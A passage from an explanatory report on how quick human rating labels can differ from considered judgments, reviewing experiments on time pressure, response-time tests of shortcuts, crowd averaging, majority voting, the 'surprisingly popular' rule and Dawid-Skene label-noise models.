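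Bago and colleagues could check for anchoring because their second group had never given a quick answer. On headlines that went against a person's politics, this group believed fewer false headlines and more true ones than the first group did in its final answers. So people in the first group hadn't fully corrected their quick answers. Bago and colleagues also found anchoring on neutral headlines, but not on those that suited the person's politics, and they have no explanation for the difference.

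When Bago and colleagues compared the hurried first answers with those of the unhurried group, they also found that time pressure had lowered belief in true headlines from the other political side. The people who answered twice showed no overall change on true headlines, so their answers alone would have suggested that quick labels on these items were fine.

To measure item-level bias, a developer should randomly assign raters to a quick group and a slow group, then compare the two groups' average labels for each item. This design doesn't show which raters would change their minds with more time, but that isn't needed to measure the bias.

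### Looking at one question at a time

Given more time, people shifted in the same direction most clearly on false headlines and, more weakly, on reasoning problems designed to mislead. Researchers knew the right answers when they selected both kinds of item, so it's still unclear what happens on an ordinary mix of questions, where a developer can't sort the true from the false in advance. Ought's data could help, since Ought has published the questions and responses for both of its tasks. The report by Evans and colleagues mostly pools the questions when it compares fast answers with slow ones.

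Most questions have too few answers to reliably estimate the average change on each one. The main dataset contains 18,577 judgments of 2,379 Fermi questions. A third of these judgments are slow, or about 2.6 per question. For political claims, it has 7,974 judgments of 1,769 statements, or about 1.5 per statement at each of the three speeds. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, estimating the average change on one question with a standard error of 5 points takes about 36 people. The pilot came closer to this, with an average of 11 people per Fermi question and 7 per political claim.

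A better approach would be to group the questions by a visible feature, such as the speaker's party or whether the claim contains a precise figure, and to choose the grouping before looking at the answers. If quick answers are only noisy, or if people are well calibrated on each kind of claim, the average quick answer in a group should match the average slow one. A group of 300 political claims would have about 450 pairs of answers. With the same standard deviation and independent changes, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, small enough to detect a shared shift of 5 points. Anchoring would hide some of that shift, though, and even the slow answers would come from people who had spent at most eight minutes.

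## How to tell bias from noise in rating data

Few developers have both quick and considered labels for the same items. A typical dataset has only quick labels, perhaps with a record of who gave each one and how many seconds it took. Such data can sometimes show that a shortcut has shifted raters' answers, and how often a rater gives different answers to the same question, but they can't show what raters would have concluded after an hour's research.

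### Fast answers and easy items

People may answer quickly because they rely on intuition or because the question is easy. The difference between the fastest and slowest labels is therefore not a reliable measure of how far intuitive judgments are biased relative to considered ones.

In the accumulation model, a rater answers as soon as her running total of evidence reaches a threshold at θ or −θ. Her average response time is (θ/μ) × tanh(μθ/2D), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. With D = θ = 1, she takes 0.30 units of time on an easy item (μ = 3) and is right 95% of the time. On a hard item (μ = 0.5), she takes 0.49 units and is right 62% of the time. Because she has no initial lean, her wrong answers on any one item take as long on average as her right ones. When equal numbers of easy and hard items are pooled, however, her wrong answers take 25% longer than her right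 ones, because most of them come from the hard items. An analyst might conclude that her intuition is good and that thinking leads her astray, even though she uses the same process on every item.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) made this criticism of research on whether people are intuitively selfish in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. In two datasets on choices between options of different value, they found that neither type of choice was systematically faster once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option. By varying one of the experiments, they could also reproduce, remove or reverse a reported link between selfishness and speed. *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on that paper by Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), describes the rival explanation as a sequential sampling model, the family that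 includes the accumulation model.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people who help others at their own expense decide faster or slower than people who don't. Evans, Dillon and Rand, in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (2015), argue that response times reflect how conflicted people feel. In their first three studies, people who chose an intermediate amount of help took longer than both the very selfish and the very generous. If response time rises and then falls with generosity, a straight line fitted to the data can slope either way, depending on how generous most participants are.

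The same confusion can arise when a question has a right answer. In *The gradual nature of economic errors*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022) found that mistakes and response times both rise gradually as the options get closer in expected value. People also differ in their usual pace. In *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2018) note that the faster of two groups may still be slow enough to be deliberating. *Slower is not always better* found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy among 391 people on the short test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, even though nearly all the wrong answers to that problem were the same.

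The speed a rater chooses also differs from the speed a deadline imposes, as Dekel and Sagi warned. When the rater in the example chooses when to stop, she is right 79% of the time across both kinds of item. Her quick answers are more accurate than her slow ones because more of them are on easy items. If a developer therefore made her answer at t = 0.1, she would be right only 65% of the time. The timestamps in most datasets record chosen speed, so they can't show how a shorter or longer deadline would affect the labels.

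### When the shortcut and the evidence disagree

*Noise and Bias*, a 2025 working paper by Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani that has not been peer reviewed, offers a better way to use response data. The analyst first names a shortcut that raters might be using, then sorts the items by whether it favours the better answer (agreement), the worse one (conflict) or neither (neutral).

If raters are only noisy, their error rate depends on how far apart the options are in value. It rises towards 50% as the gap closes, and it doesn't matter what the shortcut would have said. Now suppose that raters follow the shortcut with probability α and weigh the evidence the rest of the time. Let P_h be the chance that the shortcut leads to the answer it favours, and P_d the chance that weighing the evidence leads to the better answer. The error rates are

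conflict: (1 − α)(1 − P_d) + αP_h

agreement: (1 − α)(1 − P_d) + α(1 − P_h)

The difference in error rate between agreement and conflict is α(2P_h − 1), which doesn't depend on how hard the item is. It should therefore appear even when two options are almost equally good and weighing the evidence is no better than tossing a coin.

If the shortcut is faster than weighing the evidence, it should also affect response times. Suppose raters use it for half of their ratings, and in those they take 2 seconds and give the answer it favours 90% of the time. For the other half, they think for 10 seconds and are right 80% of the time.

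| | Agreement | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 15% | 55% |
| Average time for right answers | 5.8 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Average time for wrong answers | 7.3 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

When the shortcut conflicts with considered judgment, most errors come from using the shortcut, so they are fast. When the two agree, the shortcut is usually right, and most errors come from people who thought about the item and got it wrong, so they are slow. Comparing right and wrong answers on items of the same difficulty avoids the mistake that Krajbich and colleagues criticised.

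### Guessing the urn

In the first experiment, 166 students each played 300 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, a computer chose one of two urns with known probabilities and drew four balls from it with replacement. Students earned 0.15 Swiss francs for correctly guessing which urn it had used. The suspected shortcut was to ignore the balls and pick the urn that was more likely at the outset.

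In one version, the left urn held six black balls and three white ones, the right urn held three black and six white, and the computer chose the left urn two-thirds of the time. If it draws two black balls and two white ones, the draw favours neither urn, so the left one is still twice as likely. If it draws one black and three white, the right urn is twice as likely, because it produces that draw four times as often as the left urn but is chosen half as often. The better guess has a two-thirds chance of being right in both problems, so in that sense they are equally difficult. But the shortcut gives the better guess in the first and the worse one in the second.

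The statistical fits in *Noise and Bias* imply that a typical participant made the worse guess about 1.6% of the time under agreement, 1.9% when the urns were equally likely at the outset, and 21% under conflict. Within each group of problems, errors were more common when the urns were closer in probability, as the noise view predicts. But noise can't explain why errors were so much more common under conflict on problems of similar difficulty.

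The response times also fitted the prediction. Errors took about 35% less time than correct guesses under conflict and about 17% more under agreement. Correct guesses took about 2.3 times as long under conflict as under agreement. The differences between errors and correct guesses remained after the researchers controlled for difficulty.

As with the tilted stripes, a starting-point bias could produce a similar pattern, because students learned the odds before they saw the balls. Either way, they shared an error, but it usually wasn't large enough to mislead a majority, since even under conflict the typical student answered correctly about 79% of the time.

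### Sixteen euros for certain

The second experiment tested whether people favour certain outcomes. Each of 128 students made 132 choices between lotteries, such as €16 for certain or an 80% chance of €25. A matching choice divided both chances by four, giving a 25% chance of €16 or a 20% chance of €25. Someone who maximises expected utility (the average value to them of the possible outcomes) should choose the same prize both times. In 35% of matched pairs, students took the safer option when it was certain and the riskier one when it wasn't. They did the reverse in only 8%.

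Noise alone might produce this asymmetry. Dividing the chances by four brings the two options closer in value, so someone who really prefers the €16 is more likely to choose the other option by mistake. To test this, the researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from 32 separate choices, none involving a sure payment. They used the estimate to predict which option the student would prefer without the shortcut, and counted any later choice that went against the prediction as an error.

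When the estimated values of the two options were almost equal, students chose the better one 77.0% of the time if it was the sure payment, but only 23.5% of the time if it was the gamble. Noise alone would put both figures near 50%. A formal test estimated the gap at about 56 percentage points and found no significant gap when neither option was certain. By the formula above, α(2P_h − 1) is about 0.56, so students followed the shortcut in at least 56% of these choices. The share is higher if the shortcut didn't always lead them to the sure payment.

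As in the first experiment, errors were faster than correct choices under conflict and slower under agreement. This pattern was absent when neither option was certain.

This test can also provide evidence against a suspected shortcut. The researchers considered whether people choosing between two very small chances of winning, such as 6% and 3%, just pick the bigger prize. If people did this, errors would be more common when the safer option was better, but the researchers found no significant increase. This evidence is weak, though, because the safer option was better in only about 200 of the 2,048 choices.

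As with Enke and Graeber's lotteries, an "error" here may be a considered preference. A student may value certainty for its own sake and still take the €16 after thinking for a day. *Noise and Bias* itself cites a 2024 working paper by two of its three authors and others, *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. The effects in that title are the switches described above. So the jump is good evidence that certainty attracts people, but it doesn't show whether they would regret acting on that attraction.

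### Problems that take half a minute

Most research on this pattern has used decisions that take a few seconds. Ludwig, Ahrens and Achtziger (2020), in *Errors, fast and slow*, looked for it in word problems that took more than 30 seconds on average, which is closer to the time a rater might spend on a political claim. They gave 95 people 20 problems and showed each person either the agreement version or the conflict version of each problem.

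In one conflict problem, a company can hire a large agency that meets its deadlines 60% of the time, or two small agencies that meet theirs 70% and 80% of the time. The small ones sound more reliable, but the work is on time only if both deliver, which has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% chance. The other problems involved base rates, like the engineers and boxers described earlier, or ratios, such as comparing 2 winning envelopes out of 10 with 19 out of 100.

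| Problem type | Errors under agreement | Errors under conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 15% | 58% |
| Joint probabilities | 24% | 47% |
| Ratios | 45% | 29% |
| All problems | 27% | 45% |

The overall difference supports the idea that shortcuts caused errors, but on the ratio problems people made more errors when the supposed shortcut favoured the right answer. They may have been using a different shortcut, or the agreement versions may have been harder for some other reason. Unlike in the urn experiment, the two versions in Ludwig and colleagues' study weren't matched for difficulty, so the other two rows are also less conclusive than they look.

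Response times supported only half of the prediction. Ludwig and colleagues divided each time by the number of words in the problem and found that errors were slower than correct answers under agreement. On base-rate problems, for example, errors took about 479 milliseconds per word and correct answers about 412. Under conflict, errors were not significantly faster, and the small difference disappeared in a model that accounted for problem type.

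Slow errors under agreement, the half of the prediction that held up, are also the less informative half. *Noise and Bias* points out that errors may be slower than correct answers even when people think in only one way. If so, slow errors under agreement could occur without a shortcut, and this general slowness could hide the fast errors expected under conflict. In both of the paper's experiments, errors did tend to be somewhat slower when the shortcut favoured neither option. A developer whose raters spend half a minute on each item should therefore rely more on error rates than on timing, and shouldn't conclude from a lack of fast errors that the labels are merely noisy.

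### Asking the same rater again

A simpler test is to give a rater the same item weeks later. Whatever bias she shares with other raters affects both answers, and so does any lasting habit of her own. Subtracting one answer from the other removes both and leaves only the noise from the two occasions:

h₁ − h₂ = σ₁ − σ₂

If the noise on the two occasions is independent and equally large, the average squared difference between the two ratings is twice the variance of the occasion noise. Suppose Ana, from the earlier table of invented labels, rates Claim 1 at 0.8 and a month later at 0.6, but rates Claim 2 at 0.5 both times. Her squared differences average 0.02, so the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1. (A real estimate would need many more than two claims.) Both of her answers to Claim 1 are at least 0.4 above its slow value of 0.2, but comparing the two answers doesn't measure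 that error. If she had said 0.8 both times, the difference would be zero and both answers would still be 0.6 too high.

Confidence and speed may not reveal bias either. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* describes a model in which people form each answer by sampling considerations from largely the same pool. If someone chooses between jogging and swimming seven times, the model predicts that she will be faster and more confident when she gives her more frequent answer. Someone whose pool of considerations favors 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem could therefore give that wrong answer consistently, quickly and confidently.

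The length of the delay matters because people remember what they said. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess for each. Some people gave their second guess immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger after three weeks, when the guesses were more independent. A developer who wants to measure occasion noise shouldn't ask for a different guess, though, because that forces people to disagree with themselves.

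Averaging each person's ratings also made them better at matching unfamiliar faces in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026), where 113 people rated the same pairs of faces three times on a six-point scale.

But such gains don't show that the errors are mostly random. For any two answers and any target, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors by exactly

(h₁ − h₂)² / 4

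For Ana's two answers to Claim 1, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.26. The average of her answers is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.25. Averaging her answers therefore reduces the error by 0.01, and it would do so whatever the slow judgment was. A developer can calculate this reduction without knowing the slow judgment, but can't calculate the remaining 0.25 without it.

### A named shortcut and an outside standard

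The conflict test can detect a shared error, but the analyst has to choose the shortcut before looking at the labels. If an analyst tests 20 irrelevant features of the items and accepts any difference that would arise by chance 5% of the time, the chance of finding at least one "shortcut" is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Finding no jump for one shortcut doesn't rule out others.

The test needs a standard for the better answer that doesn't come from the quick labels. Suppose 76% of raters follow a shortcut to the wrong answer on some item. If the developer uses the majority vote as the standard, the shortcut will look correct and the right answers from the other 24% will count as errors. The analysis then can't detect the bias, because the standard contains it. Statistical models of label noise have a similar problem.

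Probability theory supplied the standard for the urns. For political claims, a developer could use fact-checkers' verdicts. If the aim is to predict slow judgments, the developer could instead pay raters like those who gave the quick labels to judge a few hundred items slowly.

Political claims also lack an obvious measure of difficulty. When a false claim sounds typical of its speaker, people may believe it for that reason or because the relevant budget figures are obscure. One way around this is to look for conflict items that well over half of the quick raters get wrong, since difficulty alone wouldn't produce that result in an unbiased crowd.

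## Does averaging many quick raters recover the slow answer?

A developer without the budget for slow judgments can usually buy more quick ones instead. The extra labels help less when the raters share more of their error.

### The error that more raters can't remove

If n raters label one item, rater i's label can be written as S + b + e(i), where S is the average slow judgment, b is the item-level bias, and e(i) is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By the earlier split into bias and variance, the mean of the n labels has a mean squared error of b² plus the variance of the average noise.

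To find that variance, square the sum of the n noise terms. The result contains n squares, each averaging σ², and n(n − 1) products of two different raters' noise. If the correlation between two raters' noise is ρ, each product averages ρσ². Dividing everything by n² gives the variance, so

mean squared error = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here ρ measures what raters still have in common after removing the bias. It might be above zero if they can see one another's answers or all work on the morning after the same news story. Spreading the work over several weeks would reduce the effect of the news story but wouldn't change b.

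The table shows the mean squared error when b = 0.2 and σ = 0.3.

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 9 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| No limit | 0.040 | 0.049 |

If raters are independent, going from one rater to nine removes most of the error, and going from nine to 100 removes very little more. With three or more raters, bias contributes more to the error than noise does, because the noise variance of a single label is only 2.25 times the squared bias.

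### Hurried crowds and patient crowds

An experiment in Keck and Tang's *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* (2020) comes close to testing this question directly. They asked 152 people for the dates of 40 historical events. One group had seven seconds per question and instructions to rely on intuition. Another had unlimited time and instructions to think carefully and ignore first impressions. Keck and Tang then averaged the answers of randomly chosen people and measured how many years each average was from the true date.

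| People averaged | Hurried | Unhurried | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 years | 190 years | 197 years |
| 10 | 99 years | 101 years | 77 years |
| 20 | 88 years | 92 years | 63 years |
| 48 | 82 years | 88 years | 52 years |

If the hurried group's errors had been independent noise, averaging 48 people would have reduced the typical error from 203 years to about 29. The error fell only to 82 years, and most of the improvement came from the first ten people.

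Across the 40 questions, the errors of two hurried people had an average correlation of only 0.07. Questions on which everyone errs in the same direction raise this correlation, so it isn't the ρ in the formula. Even such a small correlation keeps a large crowd's typical error from falling below √0.07, or about 26%, of one person's. The hurried crowd of 48 had about 40% of one person's error. One possible reason for the larger error is that a correlation doesn't measure any tendency to date every event too early or too late.

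The last column of the table suggests that the hurried crowd was not approaching the unhurried crowd's answers. If the two crowds had erred in the same direction on every question, mixing them would have given an error about halfway between theirs, or roughly 85 years. The mixed crowd's error was only 52 years, so the two must often have erred in opposite directions. Some of this is chance, since each half of the mixed crowd had only 24 people. But the errors of one hurried and one unhurried person correlated at −0.03, so hurried people's errors did not help predict unhurried people's errors.

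The contrasting instructions may have pushed the two crowds further apart than time alone would. The patient crowd was no more accurate than the hurried one, so a developer who wanted the true dates should have mixed answers from both. A larger hurried crowd would not have been a reliable way to predict the patient crowd's answers.

Keck and Tang found much the same when 98 people estimated the chances of each result in 48 World Cup soccer matches. Compared with betting odds, a crowd of ten hurried people was off by 14.7 percentage points on average, and a crowd of 31 by 14.3. A mixed crowd of 31 was off by 10.5.

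### How a vote magnifies a lean

Many labels are votes rather than numbers, and developers often keep only the majority's answer, which protects against some bias. If the slow answer is "false" and a bias raises the share of "true" votes from 10% to 40%, the majority still says "false". But if the bias pushes that share past 50%, voting makes the error worse.

Suppose each rater independently has a 40% chance of giving the slow answer on some item. A majority vote of seven raters will match the slow answer about 29% of the time, and a vote of 101 raters about 2% of the time. If each rater's chance is 60% instead, those figures rise to about 71% and 98%.

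*Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* gives the usual conditions for a majority to help: people should be right more than half the time on average, and they should make different mistakes. Checking only the average can be misleading. Raters who are right 70% of the time overall might be right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the items but only 40% of the time on the rest.

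| Raters per item | Right on the easier items | Right on the misleading items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 7 | 97% | 29% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 76% |

A crowd of 101 raters does worse than a crowd of seven. If raters had been right 70% of the time on every item, the majority of seven would have been right 87% of the time, and the majority of 101 almost always. Whether adding raters helps therefore depends on their accuracy on each item, which a developer can't work out from overall accuracy.

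### Rare cancer cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that taking the majority label from real raters can make the results worse. They reanalysed two experiments in which 96 students labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. Three specialists supplied the correct labels. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it, in blocks where they knew what share of the cells was cancerous.

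Students missed more cancerous cells and raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rarer. In blocks where 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of them. Epping and colleagues then formed crowds by drawing one, three, five or seven students' answers to the same image and taking the majority. Larger crowds missed more cancerous cells in the 10% blocks and raised more false alarms in blocks where 90% of the cells were cancerous. Otherwise, larger crowds generally made fewer errors of both kinds.

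A miss rate of 51.1% is barely above half, so a vote among a few raters should do little harm. If every cancerous image had that miss rate, a majority vote of seven raters would miss 52.4% of them, and a vote of 101 would miss about 59%. But some images are bound to be more misleading than others, and voting would do more harm on those.

The students may not have been reasoning badly. Suppose a cell has a 10% chance of being cancerous before anyone looks at it, and each of seven raters independently forms an impression that is three times as likely if the cell is cancerous as if it isn't. Each rater's odds of cancer rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, so all seven sensibly answer "not cancerous". But together the seven impressions multiply the original odds by 3⁷, or 2,187, which makes them 243:1 in favour of cancer. The unanimous vote is almost certainly wrong because every rater's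 answer already accounts for the rarity of cancer, so the vote counts it seven times. The same problem would remain with real raters, though the combined evidence would be weaker because their impressions of the same image would overlap.

Epping and colleagues instead attribute the misses to cognitive biases in how people evaluate images and respond to them. Both explanations could be true. Either way, the misses are easy to overlook, because answering "not cancerous" every time would be right on 90% of the images in those blocks.

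### Correcting the crowd instead of enlarging it

The second part of the study was a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants saw a stream of unlabeled cell images, 20% of them cancerous, mixed with test images that gave them feedback and determined their scores. Epping and colleagues randomly varied whether 20% or 50% of the test images were cancerous, and whether participants gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities.

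When cancerous cells made up 20% of the test images, individuals missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells. Crowds of nine who voted yes or no missed 28%. Crowds who gave probabilities missed considerably fewer, because an average can include the doubts of people who would have voted no. Raising the share of cancerous cells in the test images to 50% also reduced misses for both votes and probabilities but increased false alarms, even though the unlabeled images had not changed.

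Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities afterwards. They replaced each probability p with a new one, f(p), using

ln(f(p)/(1 − f(p))) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

where β shifts every answer up or down and α makes answers more or less extreme. They chose α and β to fit the test images, for which they knew the correct labels.

Correcting each person separately made things worse. When 20% of the cells in the test images were cancerous, individuals missed 58% of them after the correction, and crowds of nine missed about 55%, roughly twice as many as crowds that simply voted. This is the shrinking problem described earlier. The correction makes each person more cautious about reporting something rare, and averaging doesn't remove that caution.

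The crowd's average was still informative. In one example, about three-quarters of the images to which the crowd gave a probability between 29% and 43% were cancerous, while none of those below 14% were. When Epping and colleagues applied the same formula to the crowd's average, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. With α = 2 and β = 2, for example, the formula would turn a crowd average of 36% into 70%, but one of 10% into 8%. With this correction, the miss rate also fell as crowds grew, whereas without it the rate stayed at about 55%.

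The benefits carried over to image classifiers trained on the crowds' labels. Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the labels did. Those trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest in that condition.

A developer could try to correct quick labels of political claims in the same way, using a few hundred slow judgments in place of the test images. This would work if quick raters were too cautious about all claims, or too trusting of all of them. But the formula gives every item with the same crowd average the same correction, so if quick raters average 60% on two claims whose slow judgments are 20% and 90%, no choice of α and β can fix both. The developer would need to know something else about the claims, such as how typical each one sounds of its speaker.

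Epping and colleagues measured error against experts' labels, not against what the same people would have concluded after studying the images for longer. They didn't vary the time people had, and participants on DiagnosUs could take as long as they liked on each image. The study is therefore strong evidence that a crowd can share and magnify a bias, but it doesn't show that haste causes the bias.

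### Betting on the favourite

The form of a question can also create a shared bias. A point-spread bet on American football is settled after subtracting a set number of points from the favoured team's score (*Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, 2019). When the New England Patriots were favoured over the Pittsburgh Steelers by 6.5 points, for example, a bet on the Patriots paid only if they won by seven or more.

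Betting markets normally set the spread to give each side about a 50% chance. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) used spreads that were unfair to the favourites, so the underdog was the better bet. Fans wagered more than $20,000 on their predictions over a season. The crowd picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when the fans knew that the spreads were unfair. The bias grew as the season went on, so feedback about the results didn't correct it. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced intuitive choices.

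One of the researchers, Joseph Simmons, explains the bias in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. When people first consider a bet, they ignore the spread and answer the simpler question of which team will win, which is another example of attribute substitution. The favourite usually wins, so they lean towards it, and they rarely change their minds. In a contest he describes at his business school, colleagues made 239 such predictions, and every colleague picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

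A mild bias like this can decide nearly all of a crowd's choices. Suppose each fan has a 60% chance of picking the favourite in any game, and the spreads are unfair, so that bets on favourites win only 45% of the time. A single fan is right 49% of the time, which is close to guessing. A majority of 101 fans picks the favourite in about 98% of games, so it is right only about 45% of the time. With fair spreads, a single fan and the majority would each be right half the time, so their accuracy would not reveal the bias.

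When Simmons and colleagues asked the crowd to estimate the point difference between the two teams instead of choosing a side, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. Raters who believe the Patriots will win by four have the information they need to bet on the Steelers, but asking them which side to bet on doesn't prompt them to use it. A developer might similarly ask raters how much Massachusetts spending changed under Romney, rather than whether he cut it. That could help, but only if raters have a rough idea of the figures.

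The standard here was the result of each game. If people rarely abandon their first impression, a fan who thought about the bet for an hour might well still choose the favourite, so the quick choices may be unbiased predictions of the slow ones.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A crowd whose majority is wrong may still contain enough information to find the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person to answer a yes-or-no question and to predict what share of other people will say yes. The developer then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which the paper calls the "surprisingly popular" answer.

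The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large and historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also tend to know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so the rule picks "no".

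To see why this should work more generally, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but not which one applies, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote will be about 60%, below nearly every prediction. "Yes" wins a majority in either case, but it gets fewer votes than predicted only when it is wrong.

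Weighting votes by confidence can't replace the second question. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions that have opposite right answers, but on which ideal reasoners would vote in the same proportions and with the same confidence. One is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
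| Confidence of a yes voter | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of a no voter | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. Only the predictions differ.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on the state capital questions, each of which named the state's largest city.

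The art prices had the same problem as the blood cells. Expensive works are rare, so people who are unsure guess low, and a majority vote counts this shared caution again with each voter. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of judging it worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The "surprisingly popular" rule corrected this by, in effect, requiring only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive.

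The rule might also work on the bat-and-ball problem, because raters who avoid a shortcut can often tell that it will tempt others. In the Mechanical Turk sample described earlier, about 45% of those who gave either 5 or 10 cents chose the correct 5 cents. Frederick's respondents who answered 5 cents thought that 62% of others would solve the problem. Those who answered 10 cents thought that 92% would, so they presumably expected at most 8% to answer 5 cents. These figures come from different groups of people, but combining them gives an average prediction of about 32% for 5 cents. The actual 45% is higher, so the rule would overturn the majority and choose the right answer.

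### When few raters know better

The rule relies on some people knowing more than the rest and realising it. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that people who know more "often know other people won't share their information". He and his colleagues accept that the rule can find only the answer best supported by what the crowd already knows.

The gains were smallest among the people most like typical raters. 39 Mechanical Turk workers answered 80 general-knowledge questions, stated their confidence and predicted the vote, taking an average of 17 seconds per question. The rule made 14% fewer errors than majority voting. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. People who have no idea how others will vote tend to predict an even split, and if everyone does so, the rule returns the majority's answer.

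In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) registered their plans and then tested the rule on future events. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games, best scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
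| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races, best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen followers of the sport | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better than a majority vote among knowledgeable people and slightly worse among ordinary students predicting football. We would expect this from its assumption, but the differences are small. Among the quiz's best scorers, for instance, the rule got only two and a half more football predictions right out of 216 than a majority vote did. Among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule scored 71.8% and a majority vote scored 77.3%. A developer should therefore test raters' knowledge instead of asking them to rate it.

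The main difficulty for labels is that a slow judgment often uses facts that hardly any quick rater has. Suppose 5% of raters know the Massachusetts spending figures, and the rest split 60 to 40 in favour of believing Romney. Then 57% will call his claim true if it is false, and 62% if it is true. Even if raters understood all this and predicted, on average, that 60% would call it true, the developer would have to detect a three-point gap between the prediction and the vote when the claim is false. With 100 raters, the vote has a standard error of about five points. The developer would need about 1,100 raters to make the gap twice the standard error. At thirty seconds each, they would take more than nine hours in total, not counting the time to make their predictions, while one person could research the claim carefully in five hours.

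## Can label-noise models recover the slow answer?

A developer who can't afford more labels can try to get more out of the existing ones, usually with a label-noise model. These models treat each observed label as a corrupted copy of a hidden correct label, here the slow answer, and estimate the correct label from patterns across raters and items. They differ in which factors can affect the chance of an error. Most of them infer the wrong label on items where quick raters make the same mistake.

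### A confusion matrix for each rater

Dawid and Skene developed the best-known label-noise model for errors in medical records. Their 1979 paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patient's true response. The model describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each label to items of each true class.

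Suppose Ben calls 50% of true claims "true" but only 5% of false ones, while Cleo and Dev are each right 60% of the time on both kinds. Ben's "true" multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each "false" from Cleo or Dev multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. If true and false claims are equally common and only Ben says "true", the odds are 10 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 82%. A majority vote would call the claim false. The model can therefore correct for stable personal habits like Ben's strictness or Ana's generosity.

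Nobody knows the matrices in advance, so the developer estimates them with expectation-maximization. The method starts with a guess at each item's label, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's matrix as if those guesses were correct, then uses the matrices to calculate better probabilities for the labels. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

This works because agreement between raters carries information about their accuracy. Let a(i) be the chance that rater i is right, and suppose it is the same for true and false claims, which are equally common. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

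2 × P(i and j agree) − 1 = (2a(i) − 1)(2a(j) − 1)

With three raters, there are three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees 68% of the time, then (2a − 1)² = 0.36, and each rater is right 80% of the time. The equations also hold if each rater is right 20% of the time. Developers rule that out by assuming raters generally do better than chance, which is reasonable for a whole dataset.

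The independence assumption is harder to defend. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) says that in this model a rater's response depends on an item "only through its label", so she is equally likely to mistake any false claim for a true one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) acknowledges that the model is "a simplified version of reality" but says it has proved very useful.

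Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items but only 30% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. Their average accuracy is 70%. Two raters agree on 68% of the ordinary items and 58% of the trick questions, or 66% overall. From that agreement rate, the equation gives an accuracy of 78%. Because the raters make the same mistakes, the developer overestimates their accuracy.

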